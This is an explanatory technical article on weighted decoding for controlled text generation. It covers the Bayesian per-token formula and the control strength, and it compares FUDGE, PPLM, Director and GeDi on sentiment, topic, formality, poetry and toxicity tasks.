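# Weighted Decoding for Controlled Text Generation

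## What weighted decoding is and the formula behind it

Weighted decoding is a method for steering a language model while it generates text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to each candidate for the next piece of text. A second, usually smaller model scores how likely each candidate is to lead to text with a chosen attribute, such as positive sentiment, formality or the absence of toxic language. The software multiplies the two numbers for each candidate, rescales the products so that they sum to one, and draws the next piece of text from the resulting distribution. Unlike fine-tuning, which trains the model further on suitable examples or rewards, weighted decoding leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, point out that the method needs access only to the model's next-step probabilities, and that one scorer can often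 be used with many language models.

### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The vocabulary of a modern model often exceeds 100,000 of them. Given a prefix (the unfinished text so far), the network computes one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore changes nothing, because the constant cancels in the division. The software picks one token, appends it to the prefix and runs the network again, until the model produces a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole text x, made of tokens x₁ to xₙ, is the product of the steps:

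P(x) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁)

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four words and, after the prefix "The film was", gives "boring" a probability of 0.50, "long" 0.30, "funny" 0.15 and "superb" 0.05. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard ways to choose the next word. Greedy search always takes the most probable token, here "boring", and tends to produce flat, repetitive text. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities and draws one at random, so with k = 2 "boring" has a probability of 0.625 and "long" 0.375. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. With p = 0.9, it keeps the first three words. This set shrinks when a few tokens hold most of the probability and grows when the probability is more spread out, whereas top-k always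 keeps the same number of tokens. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax, and higher values make the draw more random. Beam search, common in older systems, extends several unfinished texts in parallel and keeps the ones with the best total score.

Work on steering often uses two measures, perplexity and KL divergence. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so if a model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Researchers commonly treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency, but this can mislead. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) reports a perplexity of 333.8 for Shakespeare's lines of verse and 44.3 for those of GPT-2 Medium, an OpenAI model from 2019. KL divergence measures how far the steered distribution has moved from the original one. It is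 the average, weighted by the steered probabilities, of the natural logarithm of each outcome's steered probability divided by its original probability. It is measured in nats and is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

### Why not wait for a text that qualifies?

Controlled generation is the task of producing text with an attribute c that the base model does not reliably supply, while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. For example, Yang and Klein describe translating Spanish into English for a user who wants formal English, where formal output is pointless if it loses the meaning of the Spanish. The target is the conditional distribution P(x|c), which is the base model's distribution over texts, given that the finished text has the attribute. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection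 Sampling* that, under a yes-or-no constraint, texts that fail have probability zero and texts that pass keep their probabilities relative to one another.

Rejection sampling is a simple way to sample from P(x|c). The base model writes a complete text, which is kept if it satisfies c and discarded otherwise, and the process repeats until a text passes. The texts that pass follow P(x|c) exactly, but getting one can take many drafts. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports a case in which only 2 of 500 drafts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, obeyed a given grammar. At that rate, it takes about 250 drafts on average to get one usable text.

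In general, if a fraction Z of drafts qualifies, the expected number of drafts is 1/Z. Lipkin and colleagues add that for a yes-or-no constraint, the KL divergence between the conditional and the original distribution is −ln Z, so the expected number of drafts grows exponentially with that divergence. (They state both facts for the choice of a single token, but the same arithmetic holds for whole texts.) A rate of 0.4% corresponds to 5.5 nats. Rejection sampling is still useful when most drafts qualify. If nine drafts in ten are already harmless, discarding the tenth wastes almost no computation. But if a text must have three independent attributes, each present in a tenth of drafts, finding one takes 1,000 drafts on average. Much of that computation goes into finishing drafts that could no longer qualify after a few words, and steering at every token is an attempt to avoid this waste.

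### From Bayes' rule to the next token

Suppose a classifier can read a finished text and return the control likelihood P(c|x), the probability that the text has the attribute. The probability that the base model writes x and that x has the attribute is P(x)P(c|x). Bayes' rule then gives

P(x | c) = P(x) · P(c | x) / P(c)

Here P(x) is the prior, the base model's distribution over texts before conditioning on the attribute. The denominator P(c) is the sum of P(x)P(c|x) over all possible texts. In *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025) identify it as the probability that a text from the base model has the attribute. This is the same Z that determines how many samples rejection sampling needs on average. Since P(c) does not depend on x, the rule shortens to P(x|c) ∝ P(x)P(c|x), where ∝ means "equal after rescaling to sum to one".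 Xefteri and colleagues also note that the prior can already include nucleus sampling, a changed temperature or instructions in the prompt, so weighted decoding can be combined with prompting.

A language model cannot use this formula directly, because it writes one token at a time and nobody can list all possible texts. Applying Bayes' rule with the prefix held fixed gives a version for a single step:

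P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, c) = P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) · P(c | x₁…xᵢ) / P(c | x₁…xᵢ₋₁)

The denominator is the same for every candidate xᵢ, so again one can drop it and rescale:

P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, c) ∝ P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) · P(c | x₁…xᵢ)

This formula is central to weighted decoding. When the full version is multiplied over all the steps of a text, each denominator cancels the control likelihood from the step before, leaving P(x)P(c|x)/P(c), the rule for whole texts. Sampling token by token therefore draws from the correct distribution if the control likelihoods are exact.

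The control likelihood P(c | x₁…xᵢ), though, is impractical to compute exactly. It is the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute, given that it begins with these tokens and the base model writes the rest. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) calls this the expected attribute probability and writes it as a sum over every possible continuation, with each one's probability multiplied by the classifier's score for the completed text. With 20 tokens still to write and a vocabulary of 100,000, the sum has 10¹⁰⁰ terms. Every practical method therefore estimates it, and much of the difference between methods is in how they do so.

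Scoring only the text so far would avoid the problem, but it would give no credit to words that help meet the constraint later. In one of Yang and Klein's experiments, the system had to write a line of exactly ten syllables that rhymed with "fear". After seven syllables it had "for this shall be the end. That's", and it could have added the rhyme "clear" immediately. It generated "pretty" first, which put "clear" in the tenth syllable, where the rhyme had to be. A scorer that checked only the current state of the line would have given "pretty" no advantage, because "pretty" does not rhyme with "fear".

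The control likelihood must depend on the candidate token as well as the prefix. A factor that depends only on the prefix multiplies every candidate's probability by the same number, which rescaling then divides out, leaving the base model's probabilities unchanged. Published formulas can obscure this requirement. In *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) write the factor at step i as P(c | x₁…xᵢ₋₁), omitting the candidate, and explain in a footnote that they keep this form for convenience although some methods include the candidate.

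### The control strength

Most versions of the method add one adjustable number, the control strength λ, as an exponent:

P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁, c) ∝ P(xᵢ | x₁…xᵢ₋₁) · P(c | x₁…xᵢ)^λ

In practice, the software works with logarithms, adding λ · ln P(c | x₁…xᵢ) to each candidate's logit before applying the softmax. At λ = 0, the added term vanishes and the base model's probabilities are unchanged. At λ = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. Larger values favour the attribute more strongly but usually make the text less fluent. The exponent λ can also change during generation. *ECO Decoding* (2025) recomputes it at every step from how spread out the model's and the scorer's probabilities are.

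Any λ other than 1 loses part of the formula's justification. Yang and Klein note that one could easily scale their scorer's output but that doing so departs from the Bayesian factorisation, and they do not scale it in their poetry experiments. The cancellation across steps also works only at λ = 1, so for other values reweighting each token by P(c | x₁…xᵢ)^λ does not produce the same distribution as reweighting whole texts by P(c|x)^λ.

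The same formula can control several attributes at once. If the attributes are independent of one another given the text, their control likelihoods multiply, so the decoder adds their logarithms to the logits. Yang and Klein built their poetry system this way, with separate predictors for metre, rhyme and the end of the sentence.

### A worked example

In the earlier example, "The film was", suppose the desired attribute is that the finished review is positive. If the scorer gives a review that continues with "boring" a 10% chance of being positive, and gives the other three words higher chances, the calculation at λ = 1 is as follows.

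| Next token | Base probability | Control likelihood | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boring | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.050 | 0.137 |
| long | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.411 |
| funny | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.120 | 0.329 |
| superb | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 0.123 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.365 | 1.000 |

The products sum to 0.365, which is the probability that the base model, without control, would continue this prefix into a positive review. Dividing each product by this sum gives the new probabilities. "Boring" falls from first place to third. "Long" now leads despite its middling control likelihood because the base model gave it a relatively high probability. "Superb" has the highest control likelihood of the four but is still the least likely choice because its prior is low. The method keeps text fluent because a token needs support from both the prior and the control likelihood.

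The shift is modest, with a KL divergence of about 0.32 nats. If only this word were reweighted and the base model generated the rest, the probability of a positive review would rise from 0.365 to 0.59. The remaining gain has to come from reweighting later tokens.

The same numbers show the cancellation. If the scorer had been given only "The film was", without the candidate words, the correct score would have been 0.365 for all four. Multiplying each base probability by 0.365 and then dividing by the sum of the products, which is also 0.365, would restore 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

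### Where the method came from

Early systems used the same arithmetic as weighted decoding, but the scores they added to the language model's were not based on probabilities. *Hafez* (Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues, 2017) described an interactive program that wrote poems on a topic the user chose. Rules enforced metre and rhyme, and a recurrent neural network, the usual kind of language model at the time, filled in the words by beam search. To let users adjust the style, the program added a weighted sum of word features to each candidate's log-probability. The eight features included whether the word was a curse, whether it repeated an earlier word, whether it alliterated with the previous one, its length and how positive its sentiment was. Words the user asked for received a weight of 5, which multiplies a word's unscaled probability by e⁵, or about 148, and banned words received −5.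 The designers chose the other default weights by intuition, and users could change them with sliders.

In 71% of 62 crowdsourced sessions, users rated at least one poem with adjusted settings above the default one. The team then fitted curves to the star ratings to choose new defaults, and 29 people who compared the old and new settings preferred the new in 59% of cases. The gain is small, but it shows that one could tune the weights from feedback. The features could not account for later words, since each scored a word by its own properties or its relation to earlier words.

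Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators*, replaced the hand-written features with trained models. To reduce repetition, contradiction and vagueness in long passages generated by recurrent networks, they built four scorers, one each for repetition, contradiction or redundancy, relevance to the context, and word choice. Their objective added a weighted sum of the scores to the language model's log-probability, with weights learned by comparing the system's continuations with human ones. Most of the scorers learned from prefixes as well as from what makes a good ending, because they would have to judge unfinished text during generation. When human judges compared the steered text with text from the same language model without the scorers, they preferred the steered text in 47% of comparisons on fiction and the unsteered text in 32%, with the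 rest ties. On hotel reviews the figures were 47% and 34%.

A year later, *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) shaped the method's early reputation. It used a small-talk chatbot to compare weighted decoding, still with hand-written word features, with conditional training, which fine-tunes the model with the desired setting as an extra input. When a user said that they were studying law, a moderate weight on rare words made the weighted-decoding bot ask how long they had been studying. A stronger weight produced "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and an even stronger one produced a string of unrelated rare words. Attributes of a whole sentence, such as whether it asks a question, were also hard to capture with word lists. Rewarding question words led to replies such as "What???????", while penalising them discouraged harmless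 statements like "I'm learning how to knit". See and colleagues concluded that the main danger of weighted decoding is that a strong weight pushes the model away from the kind of text it can write well.

This study's results for weighted decoding were mixed, although later papers cite it for the claim that the method performs poorly. In the human evaluation, which covered 28 configurations with more than 100 crowdworkers each, using weighted decoding to control repetition greatly improved the bot. Conditional training had failed at that task because it lacked repetitive examples to learn from. In head-to-head tests of interestingness against the repetition-controlled bot, versions that used weighted decoding to favour rarer words won 75.5% and 84.1% of the time, and the version with conditional training won 56.2%, although the weighted versions were less fluent and made less sense. It seems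 fairer to read the study as evidence against large hand-set weights on crude word features. None of its scorers estimated whether a finished reply would have the attribute, so it did not test the Bayesian formula.

### Where authors draw the boundary

Papers disagree about which methods count as weighted decoding. Yang and Klein reserve the term for methods that have access only to the base model's output logits and operate directly on them. They put PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models) in a separate class because it uses gradients from a classifier to alter the network's internal activations, and so needs access to the model's internals. Gu and colleagues count PPLM as weighted decoding, and as the work that the other methods follow, because it too combines a fixed language model with a classifier whose influence can be adjusted. Wang and colleagues classify DExperts, which compares two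 small language models, as "contrastive decoding", while both Gu's group and Deng and Raffel call it weighted decoding. A claim about how well weighted decoding performs at a task can therefore depend on which methods its author includes.

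## Training a classifier to score unfinished text

The control likelihood estimates how likely the finished text is to have the desired attribute. Classifiers for sentiment, toxicity or formality are widely available, but most are trained on complete texts, while a decoder has to score unfinished texts of any length, even just three words.

### Why an ordinary classifier misjudges prefixes

Training adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the labels of the training texts. If those texts are all complete, training does not determine the output for a prefix such as "The film was long". Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove this for reward models, which score how good a text is and usually learn from pairs of texts in which people preferred one to the other. A reward model can fit every pair of complete texts perfectly and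 still assign any value to a prefix. In their extreme example, the model gives zero to every prefix and the correct reward to the complete text, so a decoder using it would not change the base model's probabilities until the last token.

The theorem concerns what training allows, and a real network's outputs on prefixes are probably less arbitrary than that. A more ordinary error is that the classifier scores a prefix as if it were a complete short text. A reader knows that "The film was not" could continue with "a minute too long", but a classifier trained on whole reviews may well treat the "not" as a sign of complaint. Its output estimates whether the text would count as positive if it stopped there, whereas the formula needs the probability that the finished text will be positive.

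### How FUDGE trains its scorer

Yang and Klein solve this with a change to the training data. The name of their method, FUDGE, stands for Future Discriminators for Generation, and it works as follows:

1. Collect complete texts and label each one 1 if it has the attribute and 0 if it does not.
2. Cut each text after every token and give each resulting prefix the label of the whole text. A review of 50 tokens yields 50 training examples.
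3. Train a small classifier on these prefixes.
4. During generation, take the base model's 200 most probable next tokens, append each one in turn to the prefix, and run the classifier on the results.
5. Add the logarithm of each classifier probability to the token's logit, apply the softmax and sample.

Under this scheme, "The film was long" gets the label 1 if the review goes on to praise the film and 0 if it goes on to pan it. From these conflicting labels, the classifier learns what share of the texts with a given beginning end up with the attribute. If n training texts begin with a given prefix and k of them have the attribute, the classifier's loss on that prefix is −k ln p − (n − k) ln(1 − p), where p is its output. This loss is smallest at p = k/n. If 500 of 1,000 reviews that begin "The film was long" are positive, the best output is 0.5, which is the value "long" had in the earlier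 worked example. The share k/n is the control likelihood, provided that the training texts continue as the base model would continue them.

Rashid and colleagues prove the equivalent result for reward models. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a model trained on inherited labels learns the probability that one prefix grows into the preferred text and the other into the rejected one. Deng and Raffel's reward model also learns from prefixes, but with a different loss. In practice, data are limited and most long prefixes occur only once, so the classifier has to generalise from similar ones.

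FUDGE uses small classifiers, most of which are recurrent networks with 300 units per layer. Each classifier works only with language models that use the same tokenizer.

### Couplets, topics and translations

Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on three tasks in 2021. In the first, GPT-2 Medium had to complete the final couplet of each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets, given the couplet's first line. A rule-based checker counted a line as a success if it had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. FUDGE succeeded in 44% of cases and a fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium in 21%, while the unsteered model and PPLM never did. Shakespeare's own lines scored only 45%, largely because the checker rejects loose rhymes and archaic pronunciations. The training data, 10 million texts generated by GPT-2 Medium, contained practically no correct couplets, but each of FUDGE's three classifiers had to learn only one of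 the requirements. FUDGE's lines were less grammatical than the base model's, with an average score of 0.44 against 0.52, but no less grammatical than the fine-tuned model's.

The failures roughly show how far the scorer was from ideal. With exact control likelihoods, sampling at λ = 1 would meet a yes-or-no constraint every time, but FUDGE missed more than half the time. Yang and Klein say the method cannot guarantee the attribute because the classifier only approximates the control likelihood and the decoder considers only 200 candidates. Treating the three requirements as independent may also have added some error.

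The second task was to write about a topic, such as space or politics, given only a list of topic words. Each system wrote three 80-token passages for every combination of seven topics and 20 neutral openings, 420 in all. FUDGE's classifier takes a prefix and a word and predicts whether the word will appear later in the text. The decoder adds the logarithms of these probabilities for all N words on the list, each weighted by λ = 4/N, which on average amounts to asking for four randomly chosen words. To avoid rewarding systems for reciting the list, Yang and Klein scored them on a hidden second list containing a close relative of each topic word. The score is the average number of different hidden words in a passage. Crowdworkers also compared FUDGE with each rival in pairs, so FUDGE's rating differs slightly between comparisons.

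| Method | Success | Judged on topic (FUDGE in the same comparison) | Fluency from 1 to 5 (FUDGE in the same comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 0.59 | | |
| PPLM | 0.48 | 45% (74%) | 4.05 (4.16) |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.28 | 24% (76%) | 3.95 (4.22) |
| Base model | 0.22 | 16% (78%) | 4.11 (4.30) |
| Fixed bonus on topic words | 0.14 | 49% (75%) | 2.50 (4.21) |

FUDGE's lead over PPLM on the success score is only just significant (p = 0.04), but the gap is much wider in the human judgements. Rescoring 100 candidates instead of 200 gave a success score of 0.54, and rescoring 400 gave 0.61, so the number of candidates rescored matters little.

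The last row is a version of the older word-feature method, which adds the same amount to the logit of every topic word at every step. It kept repeating words from the given list, so judges found about half of its passages on topic. Its success score is still the lowest, because the hidden list used for scoring does not count those words. Yang and Klein tuned the bonus on a separate fantasy topic, this time counting words from the given list. A bonus of 2, which multiplies a word's unscaled probability by about 7, had almost no effect. A bonus of 4 (a factor of 55) produced 0.57 listed words per passage. A bonus of 8 (a factor of about 3,000) raised this to 1.90, but the variety of word pairs, measured as distinct pairs divided by total words, fell from 0.74 to 0.09. They chose 4, but the text on the seven test topics became repetitive anyway.

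A fixed bonus ignores context. A bonus large enough to bring in a topic word where the base model finds it unlikely will also make that word dominate wherever it is already plausible, including just after it has appeared. The bonus also doesn't raise the probability of unlisted words that would lead to a listed one. On the topic of space, FUDGE continued "The issue focused on" with a plot about "a mysterious ship that would land on Earth". The list included "Earth" but not "ship". FUDGE's classifier can raise the probability of "ship" because texts that mention a mysterious ship are more likely to mention Earth later. One passage doesn't prove that this is why "ship" appeared, since GPT-2 might have written it without the classifier, but the scores on the hidden list support the same explanation.

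The third task was to translate transcripts of informal Spanish conversations into more formal English. The formality classifier was trained only on English. It raised the translations' average formality, as scored by a separate classifier, from 0.45 to 0.51, and from 0.41 to 0.48 when the translation model had first been fine-tuned on such conversations. BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 16.98 to 17.96 without this fine-tuning and barely changed with it. The gain in formality is statistically reliable but small, and many of the edits only corrected punctuation or capital letters. All systems in this task chose the top-scoring token at each step, so the classifier could change the output only by raising another token's score above that of the translation model's first choice. At λ = 1 that may not have happened often. For comparison,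 passing the translations through a second model that rewrites informal English as formal English raised formality to 0.96, but BLEU dropped to 7.87 because much of the meaning was lost.

### PPLM and gradient steps on the hidden states

PPLM, the main method compared with FUDGE in these tests, came out two years before it. A transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and its successors, stores a set of internal values for each earlier token and uses them to predict the next one. PPLM, described in *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019), steers the text by changing these values. At each step, the model makes its usual prediction and an attribute classifier scores it. PPLM calculates the gradient, which shows how small changes to the stored values would raise the score, and adjusts the values in that direction, typically three to ten times. The model then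 predicts the next token again from the adjusted values.

Without constraints, these adjustments soon produce unrealistic text that scores well on the classifier. PPLM therefore penalises KL divergence from the original prediction and, before sampling, takes a weighted geometric mean of the new and original distributions.

The scorers are even simpler than FUDGE's, and both evaluate only one token ahead. For topics, the score is the logarithm of the total probability that the model gives to the listed words at the next position, which requires no training. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues trained a single layer on the average of GPT-2's hidden states over labelled sentences from film reviews.

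Human judges rated 11.1% of the base model's passages as on topic, compared with 46.9% of PPLM's and 35.7% of those from a weighted-decoding baseline. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that changing the hidden states works better than reweighting the output. FUDGE's later results weaken that conclusion, because FUDGE also only reweights the output and still beat PPLM on the same topics and openings. The 2019 baseline directly promoted words from a list, so its weakness may be due more to a poor scorer than to acting on the output.

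PPLM's sentiment results were more mixed. Judges found the wanted sentiment in 19.3% of the base model's passages and 39.6% of PPLM's, but PPLM lowered fluency from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5. Generating several unsteered passages and keeping the one the classifier scored highest did about as well, at 41.5%, with no loss of fluency. Combining the two methods gave 73.7%.

Dathathri and colleagues also used a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-2 away from toxic text. On prompts that other researchers had optimised to provoke racist output, steering cut the share of toxic passages from 63.6% to 4.6%. The effect was less consistent on prompts that only named an ethnic or religious group. The share fell from 10% to 6% for one group and from 12% to 4% for another, but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

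### Director and scoring the whole vocabulary at once

FUDGE has to run its classifier separately for each candidate token. *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by building the classifier into the language model. A language model's head is the layer that produces its logits. DIRECTOR adds a second head of the same shape, which turns the same internal state into a control likelihood for each token. One pass through the network therefore scores the entire vocabulary, with little more computation than ordinary generation. Training alternates between ordinary text for the first head and labelled text for the second. For the safety and contradiction tasks, every token gets the label of its whole text, as in FUDGE.

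The labelled text contains only one next token at each position, so only one of the second head's tens of thousands of outputs receives a label there. The others can drift to unsuitable values, so Arora and colleagues add a term to the loss that pulls them towards 0.5.

In the main test of Director, a chatbot with 400 million parameters replied to toxic comments from Wikipedia discussions. An independent classifier rated 60.7% of the base chatbot's replies safe, compared with 62.8% with FUDGE, 74.6% when a classifier picked the best of several finished replies, and 90.3% with Director. Adding the remedy for unlabelled outputs raised Director's score to 93.3%. Human judges rated 107 of 150 replies from Director safe, compared with 54 from the base chatbot. On a second task, avoiding contradictions in conversation, FUDGE did much better, raising the score from 77.0% to 88.0%, while Director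 reached 92.1%.

The safety comparison may put FUDGE at a disadvantage, because the baseline rescored only ten candidates at each step, while Yang and Klein used 200. When the prompt is abusive, the ten likeliest words may include few polite options. Director also usually changes the base model, because training on labelled text adjusts the network that both heads share. When Arora and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the second head, the share of safe replies fell from 90.3% to 77.5%. So a large part of Director's safety advantage came from retraining the model, which weighted decoding in the strict sense does not do. Freezing made almost no difference on contradictions (91.4%).

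Other researchers have since had good results with the frozen version. *ECO Decoding* compares FUDGE and Director on everyday dialogue, using a frozen chatbot with 176 million parameters and a fixed control strength. FUDGE produced the requested emotion in 77.0% of replies and Director in 79.9%. Director gave replies the requested purpose, such as asking a question or giving information, 71.0% of the time, compared with 41.1% for FUDGE. With Llama 2, a 2023 model with seven billion parameters, Director produced the requested emotion in 75.4% of replies.

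### Choosing and balancing the training texts

A scorer can learn from text that the base model has generated or from a corpus that people have written and labelled. Yang and Klein used generated text for poems and topics, and a human-written corpus for formality. Generated text fits the theory better, because the control likelihood assumes that the base model will finish the prefix. It is also available in any quantity. But it needs an automatic labeller, and few samples will have the attribute if it is rare. At the 0.4% rate in the earlier grammar example, 10,000 samples would contain about 40 positive ones. One way around this is to split the attribute into more common parts, as in the couplet task.

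A corpus of human writing can supply reliable labels for attributes that no rule captures, but the classifier learns how those writers finish their texts. If reviewers who call a film long usually end up recommending it, the classifier will give "long" a high score for positive sentiment, even if the base model usually continues with a complaint.

Yang and Klein did not balance positive and negative examples for the couplet task, and thought that balancing would probably have helped. Balancing makes a rare attribute easier to learn, but it also changes the classifier's probabilities. Suppose that 1% of the base model's texts have the attribute and the training set contains equal numbers of both classes. The classifier then learns odds that are 99 times too high for every prefix. Two candidates with true control likelihoods of 0.01 and 0.10 get scores of 0.50 and 0.92, so the second receives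 less than twice the weight of the first instead of ten times. Dividing the classifier's odds by 99 restores the correct values.

The scorer should be calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the prefixes it scores at 0.3 should end up with the attribute. Accuracy alone does not ensure this. A classifier can rank the candidates correctly and still steer weakly because its probabilities are too close together. *LiFi* (Shi, Cai and Yang, 2024) retested FUDGE on GPT-2 Medium with a sentiment classifier trained on 8,500 film reviews, and searched for a good control strength λ between 100 and 1,250. Since λ is an exponent on the classifier's probability, a value of 100 gives a candidate scored at 0.51 about 7 times the weight of one scored at 0.50. An exact scorer would need only λ = 1, so a search that starts at 100 suggests that the classifier's probabilities hardly varied between candidates, though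 the high range may also partly reflect a preference for the strongest control that left the text adequately fluent.

### Prompts unlike the training texts

A classifier may also rely on patterns that hold only in its training texts. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an internet forum where toxic posts tend to contain grammatical errors and civil ones do not. A classifier trained on this forum can score well by detecting bad grammar, but it would let through toxic text from a language model that always writes grammatically. The true relation between text and toxicity is the same in the forum and in the model's output, but each prompt leads the model to produce a different kind of text, and no single training set covers them all.

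How much this matters in practice seems to vary. PPLM's sentiment classifier was trained on film reviews and still had some effect on openings such as "The potato", which Dathathri and colleagues took as a sign that such classifiers generalise. Shi and colleagues found that FUDGE produced the requested sentiment about 95% of the time from neutral prompts, but only 60% of the time when it had to turn a positive prompt negative and 43% when it had to turn a negative prompt positive. DExperts, trained on the same reviews, dropped just as far. The training reviews may not be the cause, because the base model also produces few cheerful continuations after a gloomy opening, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

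The topic results more clearly suggest that the classifier is a source of errors. With a classifier trained on one set of news articles, FUDGE was on topic in 98.7% of passages on science and technology, but only about 61% of those on sport and on world news. One passage meant to be about business reported percentages of adverse events in a clinical trial. The classifier may have associated such percentages with business news.

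To remedy this, Zheng and colleagues propose training on several sources at once, such as Reddit posts and newspaper comments, and penalizing patterns that predict the label in one source but not in another. If grammar predicts toxicity only on Reddit, the classifier learns to ignore it. When the data come from one source, they create artificial groups. They first remove the real signal from the texts, for instance by shuffling the words, and train a classifier that can therefore learn only misleading patterns. They then group texts that this classifier scores similarly and train the final classifier to work in every group. In a test with synthetic data, classifiers trained for consistency across sources performed better when a misleading pattern changed. However, Zheng and colleagues used them to filter complete texts, and a classifier that scores prefixes has less text for distinguishing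 a real signal from an accidental one.

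## Using small language models as the scorer

A small language model can also serve as the scorer and, like Director, it scores every token in the vocabulary in a single pass. GeDi and DExperts both compare how likely a token is in text that has the attribute with how likely it is in text that lacks it.

### GeDi: from two predictions to a class probability

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) built the scorer in *GeDi* (short for Generative Discriminator) from a class-conditional language model, which writes text of a named class. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) on labelled texts, each preceded by a control code such as "positive" or "negative". The resulting model predicts the next word of a positive or negative review, depending on the code it is given.

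Call these two distributions P⁺ and P⁻. At each step, the decoder gives the scorer the same prefix twice, once with each code. Bayes' rule then converts the two predictions into a control likelihood for each candidate xᵢ:

P(c | x₁…xᵢ) = P(c) · P⁺(x₁…xᵢ) / [P(c) · P⁺(x₁…xᵢ) + P(c̄) · P⁻(x₁…xᵢ)]

Here c̄ is the unwanted class, and P(c) and P(c̄) are the shares of the two classes in the training data. If the classes are balanced, these shares cancel. The decoder already has the probabilities of the earlier tokens from previous steps, so two passes through the scorer are enough to score the whole vocabulary. The result goes into the usual formula as P(c | x₁…xᵢ)^λ.

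In the ideal case, GeDi gives the same answer as FUDGE. Suppose half of the reviews that begin "The film was long" in a balanced training set are positive. A perfectly trained scorer then gives this opening the same probability under both codes, and Bayes' rule returns 0.5, as FUDGE's classifier would. GeDi needs no special training on prefixes, because a language model already assigns a probability to any beginning of a text.

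The comparison also removes much of what the two classes have in common. The published version of *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the prefix "The party was" and a scorer trained on film reviews. The scorer gives "cinematic" a probability of 0.2 under either code, because the word appears in both positive and negative reviews. Generating text directly from the positive distribution would therefore bring film vocabulary into a sentence about a party. Comparing the two equal probabilities instead gives "cinematic" a control likelihood of 0.5, which favours neither class. "Amazing" has a probability of 0.09 under the positive code and 0.01 under the negative one, so its control likelihood is 0.9.

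### Why GeDi normalises by length

The unmodified formula works badly on long texts. Krause and colleagues found that late in a text it often gave every candidate a class probability of almost exactly 0 or 1, which leaves nothing to choose between. Small differences between P⁺ and P⁻ multiply. If each token is on average 1.2 times as likely under the wanted class, the odds in favour of that class reach about 9,100 to 1 after 50 tokens, and no ordinary next word can change them noticeably. GeDi therefore takes the i-th root of each text probability, where i is the current length:

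P(c | x₁…xᵢ) = P⁺(x₁…xᵢ)^(1/i) / [P⁺(x₁…xᵢ)^(1/i) + P⁻(x₁…xᵢ)^(1/i)]

In the example, the odds after 50 tokens are now 1.2 and the class probability is 0.55. However, the root also shrinks the influence of each new token as the text grows. Suppose that, in a text with the same average ratio of 1.2, one candidate word is three times as likely under the wanted class and another is equally likely under both. At λ = 30, the value used for sentiment, GeDi multiplies the first word's probability relative to the second by about 18 if it is the fifth token, but by only 1.3 if it is the fifty-first. The normalised score is also no longer the Bayesian control likelihood, so λ = 1 has no special status in GeDi as published.

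### Film reviews steering the text of novels

Krause and colleagues tested whether the comparison removes the subject of the training texts. They trained the scorer on IMDb film reviews and used it to steer GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 50 openings of book chapters. Three crowdworkers rated each continuation from 1 to 5 for positivity and for how much it read like a book. The table gives the published results for greedy search with a repetition penalty. CTRL is an older class-conditional model whose sentiment codes came from Amazon reviews.

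| Method | Positivity, steered positive | Book-like, steered positive | Positivity, steered negative | Book-like, steered negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 3.73 | 4.18 | 2.15 | 4.21 |
| PPLM | 3.70 | 4.31 | 2.57 | 4.31 |
| GeDi's scorer writing alone | 3.13 | 3.18 | 2.30 | 2.70 |
| CTRL | 2.85 | 3.76 | 2.87 | 3.59 |

Unsteered GPT-2 XL scored 3.16 for positivity and 4.45 for resemblance to a book.

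The most informative comparison is between the first and third rows, which use the same trained weights. When the scorer wrote the text itself, raters thought 61% of its passages resembled film reviews. Given a scene in which a woman offers her visitors a chair, it soon wrote "this is one of those movies that you can watch over and over again". When the same model only steered GPT-2 XL, fewer than 5% of passages resembled reviews. GeDi's advantage over PPLM is less clear. With greedy search, the two were equal on positive sentiment and GeDi was better on negative sentiment, while with nucleus sampling GeDi was better on both.

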